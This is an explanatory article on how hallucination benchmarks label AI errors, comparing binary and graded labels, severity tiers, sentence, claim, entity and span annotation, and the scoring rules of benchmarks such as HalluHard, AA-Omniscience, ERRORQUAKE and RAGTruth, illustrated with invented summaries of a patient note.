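# Graded Labels for AI Hallucinations: Marking Partial Errors and Severity in Benchmarks

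## What is a hallucination label, and what is it used for?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. The resulting text is usually fluent, but some of it is wrong. A hallucination is content in an AI output that is false or unsupported by the source the model worked from. Examples include invented court cases, references to papers that do not exist and wrong details in the summary of a document. To find out how often hallucinations happen, researchers collect outputs, check them and label them. Most labels are binary, marking a whole output or part of it as either hallucinated or not hallucinated. A graded label uses a number or more than two ordered values to record how much is wrong or how bad the error is.

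Three invented summaries of one patient note show how errors with the same label can differ in severity. According to the note, Mr Lee was admitted to hospital on 3 March with pneumonia and is allergic to penicillin. Summary A gives the admission date as 2 March but is otherwise correct. Summary B has the right date and diagnosis but lists no drug allergies. Summary C describes another patient throughout. A binary label for the whole output would mark all three as "hallucinated". The error in A is probably harmless, but the one in B could lead someone to give Mr Lee penicillin. C is wrong in every line, so a reader may notice and discard it.

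### False, or only unsupported

The definition joins two standards that usually go together and sometimes come apart. Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. Faithfulness is agreement with the source the model worked from. Suppose that the clerk who typed the note made a slip, and that Mr Lee really arrived on 2 March. Summary A is then factual but unfaithful, because its date is true and nothing in the note supports it. A summary that copied 3 March would be faithful and false. (In everything that follows, the note is correct.)

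In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) allow for both combinations. They treat hallucination as a property of the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit being judged, taken together, so the same sentence can change its label when the evidence changes. They also distinguish statements that the evidence contradicts from statements that it leaves undetermined. The missing allergy in B contradicts the note. If a summary had added that Mr Lee smokes, the note would neither confirm nor contradict it. Both are hallucinations in the sense above, since the note supports neither.

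Benchmarks also differ in which errors they count as hallucinations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination purely as a lack of grounding, and excludes reasoning errors (its example is 1+1=3) and errors that come from stale training data. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and the benchmark then checks that source. In one example, a model claims that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cites the correct paper. But SimpleQA required answers that do not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination even though the reference is valid.

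### Ranking, testing and training

The most visible use of hallucination labels is to rank models. Researchers run several models on the same questions, label the outputs and publish the share of each model's outputs labeled as hallucinated. That share can also count toward broader rankings. In the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5% of a model's overall score.

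Labels also serve to test detectors. A detector is a program or model that predicts whether, or where, an output contains a hallucination; a hospital might run one over every summary before a doctor sees it. To test a detector, researchers take outputs that already carry labels they trust, withhold the labels and compare the detector's predictions with them. The labels are now the answer key, and a detector that disagrees with a bad label loses marks for being right. Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ as

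$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the label in the answer key, $\hat{\ell}$ is the detector's prediction after conversion into the benchmark's format, $\mu_B$ is the benchmark's metric, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the benchmark's outputs. $B$ appears on the left because the score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. Changing the outputs, the labelling rule, the unit or the conversion can change the score even if the detector stays the same.

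Finally, labels are used for training. A detector can learn from labelled outputs. Developers can also train the model that writes the text, by rewarding outputs with a clean label and penalising the others. The training signal then omits any distinction that the labels omit, so a yes-or-no penalty for the whole output is the same for summary A and summary B.

### How a binary benchmark works

The coding part of HalluHard is about as plain an example as one could want. Fan and colleagues assembled 200 opening requests in four programming languages, such as a request for five Scala libraries that do a particular job. A second model plays the user and adds two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three responses and each tested model produces 600. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, reads every response in full. It looks for commands that install packages which do not exist,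 for imports of non-existent packages or functions, and for calls to invented functions or with invented arguments. A single hit marks the whole response. The hallucination rate is

$$H=\frac{\text{hallucinated responses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without web search, hallucinated in 154 of 600 responses (25.7%). A working script with one made-up argument counts as one hallucinated response, the same as a script built entirely on a fictitious library.

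For its other three domains (law, research and medical guidelines), the benchmark labels individual claims, each a single statement that a judge can check separately. It uses 100 opening questions per domain, three responses to each question and up to five sampled claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims per domain. For each claim, the judge searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the cited source, including PDFs, and decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the content. If either check fails, the claim is labeled hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the judge could check. This method locates errors more precisely than labeling whole responses, but each claim still gets only a yes or a no. On a little over 120 claims from ten responses, the judge's verdicts matched the consensus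 of two postgraduate annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content.

One rate is enough to rank models. It is not enough for a detector, which can go wrong in two directions, by raising false alarms and by missing errors. Take 100 invented summaries, 20 of them hallucinated, and a detector that flags 25:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
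| Clean | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The detector is right on 85 of the 100, but a detector that never flags anything would be right on 80. Three other measures are more informative.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are real errors: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- **Recall** is the share of real errors that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

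The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't easily get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. A detector that flagged all 100 summaries would have perfect recall but a precision of 20%, giving an F1 of 0.33.

All of these depend on a threshold. Most detectors produce a score, say from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the score at which a summary is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice by measuring the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated summary above a random clean one. With 20 hallucinated and 80 clean summaries, there are 1,600 pairs. If the hallucinated summary has the higher score in 1,360 of them, AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table records only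 which side of one threshold each summary fell on.

### Why headline rates differ so much

In HalluHard's February 2026 results, the lowest average hallucination rate was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, and the highest was 85.1%, for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano. HalluHard's own site, the *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, also puts the strongest configurations at roughly 30%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, has far lower figures at the top of its table, with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

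Part of the gap may reflect progress, since the models in HalluHard's table are older. But the gap can be just as wide for a single model. Aigazine's report on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives the model's "thinking" version an error rate of 0.8% of claims on prompts that imitate ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Fan and colleagues measured 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and 38.2% when it could search the web. Their questions deliberately target niche knowledge, and they count a claim as a failure if its citation does not support it, even if the claim is true.

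A hallucination rate depends on the unit counted as well as the difficulty of the test. In OpenAI's test, 5.8% of the same model's responses contained at least one major error, about seven times the share of incorrect claims. The rate per response is higher because a response contains many claims, and one major error is enough to count against it. HalluHard's headline figure of 30.2% mixes the two units. It is the unweighted average of three rates per claim (33.0%, 29.6% and 29.2%) and one rate per response (29.0%, for coding).

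AA-Omniscience divides by something else again. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it as a test of factual recall and of whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without tools. An AI grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is

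$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This fraction excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, not how often a user will see a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, as its description implies, the model got about 22% of all questions wrong. Dividing those 22 points by the 32 that were not correct gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, got fewer than 5% of all questions wrong.

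| Test | What it counts | What it divides by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard: law, research, medicine | Claims with a bad reference or unsupported content | Sampled claims that the judge could check | 29.2% to 33.0% (Claude Opus 4.5 with web search) |
| HalluHard: coding | Responses with at least one invented package, import or call | All responses | 29.0% (the same model) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Incorrect answers | Incorrect, partial and unattempted answers | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
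| OpenAI's test, by claim | Incorrect claims | All claims | 0.8% (GPT-5.2 Thinking) |
| OpenAI's test, by response | Responses with a major error | All responses | 5.8% (the same model) |

Under the AA-Omniscience fraction, a model that replaces refusals with correct answers and makes no new mistakes gets a worse hallucination rate, because the denominator shrinks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the older version of the benchmark, reports the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, so nearly every response it failed to get right must have been a partial answer or a refusal. The treatment of partial answers is more relevant to graded labels. The grader labels half-right answers separately, but the formula counts them only in the denominator, so they have the same effect as an "I don't know".

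### Credit for abstaining is another matter

A well-known criticism of right-or-wrong grading, from Kalai and colleagues, resembles the case for graded labels but concerns guessing rather than degrees of error. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post on the subject, says that evaluations that look only at accuracy reward guessing. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess earns $p$ on average and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so guessing never lowers the average score. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which is better than admitting ignorance only when the model is more likely right than wrong. The net score of AA-Omniscience works this second way, since correct answers add points, incorrect ones subtract them and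 refusals leave the score unchanged.

The results of a side experiment by Fan and colleagues fit the argument. Across 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about artworks or papers that the researchers had made up, and were more likely to hallucinate about real but obscure ones. The researchers' guess is that obscure items leave enough of a trace in the training data to give an attempted answer a chance of being right.

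All of this concerns how to score a model that declines to answer, not how to score the severity of a wrong answer. None of the three summaries of Mr Lee's note abstains, and a rule that deducts one point per hallucinated output would deduct one point from each. A benchmark could also grade the three from mild to dangerous and still give no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis has changed the reward for abstaining, but its benchmark deducts the same amount for an incorrect date whether it is off by a day or a century.

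## What does a yes-or-no label leave out?

Calling all three summaries of Mr Lee's note "hallucinated" is correct, but it leaves out four things a doctor would want to know: extent, location, severity and certainty. Extent is how much of the output is wrong, which is one date in summary A and every line in summary C. Location is where the error is. A doctor who knows that the admission date is wrong can fix A in seconds, but one who knows only that A contains an error has to check every line against the note. Severity is how much the error matters to the person relying on the summary. The missing allergy in B matters more than the wrong date in A. Certainty is how sure anyone can be that the label is right. The date in A, 2 March, is clearly wrong. But if a summary called the pneumonia "serious" and the note did not mention how ill Mr Lee was, some annotators would mark the word as an error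 and others would not.

### More hallucinations, less harm

Accounting for severity can reverse a ranking of AI systems, as Ehud Reiter argued in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025). Suppose a system summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If it wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably won't change the care. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations overall may be preferable if fewer of them do damage. In an invented example, one system makes 50 errors in 1,000 summaries, 2 of them dangerous, and another makes 30 errors, 10 of them dangerous. The first is a better choice for a hospital, even though a plain count of hallucinations ranks it lower.

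The argument only works if the mix of errors differs between systems. If one error in ten were dangerous for every system, the system with the fewest errors would also have the fewest dangerous ones. There is some evidence that the mix does differ. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations by speech-recognition systems, used GPT-4o mini to grade each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe. More than 25% were severe for three of the systems, and more than 38% for three others. Taking 25% and 38% at face value, a system with the lower rate could hallucinate about 1.5 times as often without producing a larger number of severe errors. However, the grades come from a single AI judge. Its grades were highly consistent across five runs on each case, but that doesn't show that people would grade the same way.

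Dangerous errors can also be too rare to change the total much. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) breaks down 59 audit entries that experts confirmed as hallucinations. Wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of them, and errors in the strength or logic of a recommendation made up 23.7%. Fabricated attribution, which the researchers consider the most clinically dangerous type, was the rarest, with six entries (10.2%). If those six doubled, the total would rise only from 59 to 65.

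One remedy is to count errors separately by severity. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models transcribe images of handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, and sorts whatever a model invents into three tiers. The top tier is for invented drugs and wrong active ingredients, which can directly harm a patient. The second is for invented clinical values, such as a diagnosis that is not on the page, and the third is for invented administrative details, which the researchers call "wrong, not dangerous". They report a count for each tier instead of one blended rate, partly because a rate does not show how many events it is based on.

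Doubt about whether something is an error is harder to put into tiers. Reiter cites a basketball report with the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Readers disagreed about whether it was a hallucination because some count three players in a frontcourt and others two. Another report gave Marc Gasol's points for the Grizzlies and then added that Isaiah Thomas scored 15, which was true, but Thomas played for the other team. Reiter would count the sentence as a hallucination because it leads readers to believe something false, while a checker who looks only at literal truth would pass it. A binary label records only the view that prevailed. A soft label would record the disagreement as the share of annotators who marked the text, such as 0.6 if three out of five did. It would not measure severity, since all five would mark the harmless error in Mr Lee's admission date.

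### The same partial error, opposite labels

A binary label forces researchers to call a mostly correct answer either hallucinated or not, and they disagree on which. The strictest rule counts a response as hallucinated if it contains a single error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to RAGTruth, a dataset of AI responses in which people marked the spans that the source contradicts or does not support. A response with one marked span counts as hallucinated, however long it is, and 943 of the 2,675 responses in the test have at least one. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) is just as strict with answers to general-knowledge questions. Under its protocol, a response with a wrong date or name counts as hallucinated even if the main answer is correct.

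For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) gave 827 Arabic questions to 17 models and labelled the answers by hand. If the main answer is right but some details are wrong, the annotator labels it "no hallucination" and copies out the false span of text.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge score each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and they count anything below 5 as hallucinated. Their rubric describes scores of 4 and 5 the same way, as "noticeable factual problems", so two answers that fit the same description can get different labels. The prompt they use for their training data is much stricter and counts an answer as hallucinated if it has any issue, including vagueness or a missing critical fact. An answer with one small error can therefore be labeled hallucinated in training but not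 in the evaluation.

In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn a 1-to-5 score into a yes-or-no label with a cutoff at 3. They ask models about things that are missing or unreadable in an image. The scale runs from a refusal to an elaborate invention, so it measures how confident and detailed a false claim is, not how much harm it could do.

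The table applies these rules to Mr Lee's summaries, assuming that the allergy line in B reads "none". If B had no allergy line, annotators would have no words to mark, and B could pass as clean under a rule that counts spans. The scores are estimates based on the published rubrics.

| Rule | A: wrong date | B: allergies "none" | C: another patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marked span or false detail is enough (Liu and colleagues; Valjakka and colleagues) | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
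| The main answer decides (Alansari and Luqman) | Not hallucinated, span recorded | Depends on what counts as the main answer | Hallucinated |
| Any issue at all (Chaduvula and colleagues, training) | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Below 5 out of 10 (Chaduvula and colleagues, evaluation) | Not hallucinated (8 or 9) | Depends on whether the judge weighs the number of errors or their gravity | Hallucinated (0 to 3) |
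| At least 3 out of 5 (Jiang and colleagues) | Hallucinated (4) | Hallucinated (4) | Hallucinated (5) |

B is the summary most likely to hurt Mr Lee, but every rule gives it the same label as A, C or both.

Automatic labelling adds more thresholds. Many studies of hallucination detectors label an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, using the ROUGE-L score, which runs from 0 to 1. According to Valjakka and colleagues, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) accept an answer as correct above 0.3, while Chen and colleagues (2024) require more than 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.4 would count as correct in the first study and hallucinated in the second.

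How much the choice of rule matters in practice depends on how often answers are partly wrong. Alansari and Luqman report partial hallucination rates of 0.00% to 0.04%, but one answer out of 827 is already 0.12%, so these figures must be proportions rather than percentages, meaning 0% to 4%. Grok 4 had the 4% rate. Only about 34% of its answers were free of factual and faithfulness hallucinations, so if the 4% refers to all 827 answers, roughly one in eight of the answers labelled clean contained a false detail. For GPT-5, the most accurate model in the test, the same calculation gives about one in 75. The models were also instructed to answer briefly and without extra detail, which probably reduced partial errors.

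A threshold can even change whether training appears to help or hurt. Chaduvula and colleagues tested models before and after direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After the standard version of this training, the average factuality score of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 7.80 to 7.90, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 7.2% to 8.0%. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 8.00 to 8.04, and its hallucination rate rose from 7.2% to 9.2%. Both measures can rise together if many acceptable answers improve a little while a few drop below the threshold of 5. These changes are small and could be noise.

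### Longer answers are more likely to fail

When one error is enough, the label also depends on how much the model writes. If each claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that gets 2% of its claims wrong makes at least one error in 9.6% of answers with 5 claims and 45.5% of answers with 30 claims, even though its accuracy per claim is the same.

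Giving each answer a yes-or-no label can rank the less accurate model ahead. A model that gets 4% of its claims wrong and writes 5 claims per answer has a hallucination rate of 18.5%. A model that gets 1% wrong and writes 30 per answer has a rate of 26.0%. The rate per answer is still informative, because someone who reads the longer answers does meet more errors (0.3 per answer on average, against 0.2). But it doesn't show whether a model's rate is high because it often gets claims wrong or because it writes more claims.

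Real errors are rarely independent. Once a model has confused two patients, as in summary C, every later line is likely to be wrong too. In 100 answers of 30 claims each, 60 wrong claims could fill 2 answers completely, giving a hallucination rate of 2%, or fall one to an answer, giving a rate of 60%. A count of wrong claims in each answer would distinguish these cases. Alansari and Luqman saw a loose link between answer length and partial hallucinations in their own data. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet wrote more than 20 words per answer and had more partial hallucinations than GPT-5, which wrote about 8, but Grok 4 had the most, with an average of only 14 words.

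### Do models with equal error rates differ in severity?

Reiter's argument would be stronger with evidence that models can make the same number of errors but differ in how severe those errors are. Wang (2026) claims to have found this in *ERRORQUAKE*. An AI model wrote 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, and 21 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) answered them. Two other AI models then scored the severity of each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. The final score is their average, or the median of three scores if the first two differ by more than a point. A trivial off-by-one error in a date scores 0.5, the wrong year for a major event 2.0, an answer built around a wrong central claim 3.0, and an invented court case 4.0.

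Wang then borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes, where small tremors outnumber large ones in a regular proportion:

$$\log_{10} N(M\ge m)=a-bm$$

$N(M\ge m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, $a$ sets the overall number, and the slope $b$ describes how fast the number falls as severity rises. If $b$ is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller $b$ means a larger share of the errors is severe.

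In Wang's main result, 85 of the 210 pairs of models have error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both get 58.6% of answers wrong but have slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 respectively, so DeepSeek should have the worse errors.

Wang's own counts do not support that. Per million questions, DeepSeek would make 4,261 errors with a severity of 3.0 or more, and Ministral 4,260. At 2.5 or more, DeepSeek has fewer (11,028 against 18,291). The slopes differ largely because the software chooses where on the scale each fit begins. In the paper's full results, the fit for DeepSeek starts at 0.5, so it includes trivial slips, while the one for Ministral starts at 2.5. Applying the paper's formula to its published counts, with the same starting point for both models, gives:

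| Fit starts at | Slope, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Slope, Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

DeepSeek has the smaller slope only when the fit starts at 2.5, and the gap is then 0.19 instead of 0.47.

The starting point of each fit also determines the direction of another of the paper's findings. Wang reports that larger models have relatively more severe errors, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope across 14 models. The correlation becomes +0.84 if every fit starts at 1.5, and +0.79 if every fit starts at 0.5. Wang discloses the reversal and reads it as two real effects: larger models make fewer small slips, but more of their remaining errors are catastrophic. However, the original fits for five of the six smallest models start at 3.0, while the one for Gemma-2-27B, among the largest, starts at 0.5, so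 the −0.56 correlation compares slopes from different parts of the scale.

The ranking of models by slope also depends heavily on the number of severity levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation fell to 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep the full scale, but the human rater in a pilot study could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels. The full-scale ranking therefore depends on distinctions that the rater could not reliably make.

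The scores are noisy. The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement between raters, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It was 0.37 for a single AI judge and 0.55 for the average of two, compared with 0.66 for a single human rater and 0.85 for the average of three. The AI judges also tend to overstate how severe errors are. When an expert reviewed 340 answers that they had scored 2.0, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that the human rater scored 2.5 or higher, but judging from the published percentages, there were only two such answers among the 11 flagged.

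The source of the 85 pairs is also unclear. Wang attributes them to human scoring, but the three human raters scored only 519 answers, from 15 of the 21 models, which make 105 pairs, not 210. The paper also mentions human scoring of 186,521 answers, but the appendix it cites for this contains only results from AI judges. The AI judges' scores give 31 pairs, and other ways of combining the two judges' scores give from 7 to 58.

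Wang backs the claim with a theorem that a model's severity profile can't be derived from its error rate. In the proof, Wang chooses any share of wrong answers and, separately, any spread of severity among them, so two imaginary models can have the same error rate but different severity profiles. The same argument applies to any two quantities that can vary independently, such as error rate and answer length, and it has no bearing on whether real models differ in this way.

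A simpler comparison in the paper is more convincing because it needs no slopes. Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar error rates, 59.2% and 60.7%, but the judges gave a score of 3.0 or more to about 13 of Qwen's roughly 4,000 answers and 39 of Llama's. Among all the pairs with similar error rates, Wang finds 58 with a statistically significant difference in the rate of such errors, after correcting for the number of tests. Reiter's argument depends on such differences, but the judges' scores are again the weak point. In the audit of scores of 2.0, the share of exaggerated scores ranged from 15% for some models to 55% for others, and it was higher for verbose answers. A threefold difference could therefore partly reflect how the models write. Many answers from small models also had only one judge, and Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest, had a lower error rate than DeepSeek-V3.2, which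 is hard to believe.

In ERRORQUAKE, Wang also cites Asgari and colleagues (2025) as earlier work that graded hallucinations in three levels, but a search for the cited title on the preprint server arXiv finds no such paper. It may exist elsewhere, but until someone locates it, it can't count as independent support. ERRORQUAKE makes it plausible that models with equal error rates differ in how often they make severe errors, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is.

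### Cutting a grade later

Someone might object that a benchmark needs to record only a yes-or-no label, because users need only a yes-or-no decision. A hospital, for example, either files a summary or sends it back.

Users differ in which errors they can accept. Suppose annotators grade the three summaries for possible harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (dangerous). They give A a 1 and B a 3, and they give C a 2 because a reader would probably notice that it describes someone else. A pharmacy that wants to stop only dangerous errors can reject summaries graded 3, which means only B. A records office that needs every date to be right can reject anything graded 1 or higher, which means all three. Both get their yes-or-no labels from the same grades. If the annotators had only marked each summary "hallucinated", someone would have to read the summaries again for the pharmacy.

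This works only if the grade measures what the user cares about. On Jiang and colleagues' scale, a flat statement that Mr Lee arrived on 2 March would score about 4, and "he may have no allergies" about 3. No threshold would stop the dangerous claim about allergies and pass the harmless one about the date. Grades also have to be reliable near the threshold. If annotators cannot tell a 2 from a 3, a threshold between those grades gives noisy results, and asking annotators directly whether the error is dangerous might work better.

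A benchmark can also record both a yes-or-no label and the size of the error. Somil and colleagues give no partial credit for near misses on safety-relevant details of a prescription, because a nearly correct dose is still wrong. They separately measure how far off each answer was and use that to diagnose the model.

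## How can a partly wrong answer be marked?

A benchmark can record where an answer goes wrong by giving each part of it a separate label. The part can be a sentence, a claim, an entity (a name, date, drug or other specific thing) or a span, which is a marked stretch of characters or words. To compare the four, suppose that the summaries of Mr Lee's note read as follows:

| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
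| A | Mr Lee entered hospital on 2 March with pneumonia. He is allergic to penicillin. |
| B | Mr Lee entered hospital on 3 March with pneumonia. He has no known allergies. |
| C | Mrs Khan entered hospital on 9 June with a broken hip. She is allergic to latex. |

### Sentences

*ANAH*, a dataset of answers to factual questions in English and Chinese, labels every sentence. The annotator finds the relevant passage in a reference document, then chooses one of four labels and writes a correction if the sentence is wrong. The label is "no hallucination" if the sentence agrees with the reference, "contradictory" if it conflicts with the reference, "unverifiable" if the reference offers no evidence for it, and "no fact" if it contains nothing to check, such as "I hope my reply is helpful". Annotating by hand takes about 20 minutes per answer, so GPT-4 drafts the annotations and people correct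 them. The dataset has about 12,000 labelled sentences from 4,300 answers.

In summary A, the first sentence is contradictory and the second is fine. In B it is the other way round, so each has one bad sentence out of two. Both sentences in C are bad, but their label is less obvious because the note doesn't mention Mrs Khan. A literal-minded annotator would call them unverifiable, while one who assumes the summary is about Mr Lee would call them contradictory.

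Sentence labels work badly when a sentence is half right. One answer in ANAH credits the mathematician Omar Khayyam with work on the theory of numbers and with helping to develop the decimal system. The reference supports the first claim but has no evidence for the second, and the whole sentence is labeled "unverifiable", just as it would be if both claims were made up. The correction is more informative than the label because it deletes only the second claim.

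Unlike a label for the whole answer, sentence labels show the order in which errors occur. ANAH uses this to test whether hallucinations snowball, with one making later ones more likely. In English, 58.5% of sentences that followed a hallucination in the same answer were hallucinated, compared with 14.6% of other sentences. But the dataset mixes answers from GPT-3.5, which had the reference document, with answers from an early version of the small model InternLM-7B, which did not. About 9% of English sentences were hallucinated in the first group and 57% in the second. If the figures pool equal numbers of answers from each model, a second sentence would be hallucinated about 51% of the time after a hallucinated first sentence and 24% of the time otherwise, even without snowballing. Much of the gap could therefore come from mixing the two sets of answers.

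### Claims

To label claims, an annotator or a model rewrites the answer as short statements that make sense by themselves, so "He is allergic to penicillin" becomes "Mr Lee is allergic to penicillin". The annotator then checks each statement against the evidence. The best-known score of this kind is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

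Summary A yields four claims: Mr Lee entered hospital, he did so on 2 March, he had pneumonia, and he is allergic to penicillin. Three are correct, so A scores 75%. B also scores 75%, because only its claim about allergies is false. C scores 0%.

The score depends on how finely someone splits the text. Here are four ways to split summary A:

| Split | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole summary is one claim | 0 of 1 | 0% |
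| One claim per sentence | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The four claims above | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The same, with "in March" and "on the 2nd" as separate claims | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The summary has the same single error each time. Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from different splitting rules are not interchangeable, even when the claims are checked the same way. A model can also raise its score by adding obviously true statements, without fixing any errors.

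Splitting also produces statements that nobody could check. If summary A also called Mr Lee a pleasant man, a method that counts every statement would lower the summary's score to 60% (three of five). *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriScore, a later method by Song and colleagues (2024), as evaluating only verifiable claims. It would leave out the remark about Mr Lee, and the score would stay at 75%. But someone has to decide what is verifiable. "His pneumonia is serious" could be an opinion or a medical finding. If the filter removes it as an opinion, an unsupported statement about his health goes unchecked.

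Some methods use a stricter format. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) write each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). They point out that one sentence can contain several facts and one fact can be spread over several sentences. When they asked a model to correct its own text, giving it a list of suspect facts increased the factual content by 35.5% over a baseline, compared with 10.6% for a list of suspect sentences. Triples don't represent conditions and hedges well, though. "Avoid penicillin unless there is no alternative" has no obvious triple, and the part after "unless" may matter most to a doctor.

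### Entities

Entity labels require less interpretation. The annotator lists every name, date, number, drug and diagnosis in the answer and checks each against the source. One of the four entities in summary A is wrong (2 March), while all four are wrong in summary C.

Summary B passes because the three entities it mentions (Mr Lee, 3 March and pneumonia) are all correct. Its dangerous sentence, that there are no allergies, contains no drug name to check. Entity labels also miss errors in the relationships between entities. "Doctors gave Mr Lee penicillin for his pneumonia" contains only entities from the note, but the note doesn't support it and the treatment could kill him.

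### Spans

Annotators can mark the exact span of words that is wrong. The main example is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents or data that a system gives it. According to *CORTEX* (2026), *RAGTruth* is the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to test detectors word by word.

Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses by giving six models the same 2,965 tasks. The models answered everyday questions from three passages, described a restaurant or bar from structured data, and summarised news. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field saw the source next to the six responses, highlighted each hallucinated span of text and assigned it one of four types. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed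 considerably. The annotators marked 14,289 spans in 7,664 responses (43.1% of all responses).

Counting hallucinated spans can rank models differently from counting hallucinated responses. Mistral-7B had more hallucinated responses than Llama-2-13B (1,953 against 1,677) but fewer hallucinated spans (3,562 against 3,799). Which model is worse depends on whether a second error in the same response counts.

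The four types combine two distinctions. A *conflict* contradicts the source, while *baseless information* goes beyond it, and each can be *evident* or *subtle*:

| Type | Definition in RAGTruth | Invented example for Mr Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly contradicts the source and is easy to verify, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name | "entered hospital on 2 March" |
| Subtle conflict | Changes the intended meaning, often by using a word with different implications | "penicillin upsets his stomach" |
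| Evident baseless information | Adds made-up details | "he lives with his sister" |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds inferences, opinions or feelings | "he is worried about his health" |

By these definitions, "evident" and "subtle" describe how easily a reader can notice an error, not how severe it is. A misspelled name is evident and usually harmless. Replacing an allergy with an upset stomach is subtle, but it could persuade a doctor that penicillin is safe. Niu and colleagues blur this distinction when they report their results and call the evident types "more severe". Giving evident errors more weight on that basis would penalise the wrong date more than the upset stomach.

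RAGTruth also has two flags for disputed cases. One marks statements that may be true but lack support in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The other marks cases where a model treated an empty data field as "no". A user who cares about factuality but not faithfulness can ignore statements with the first flag without relabelling the data.

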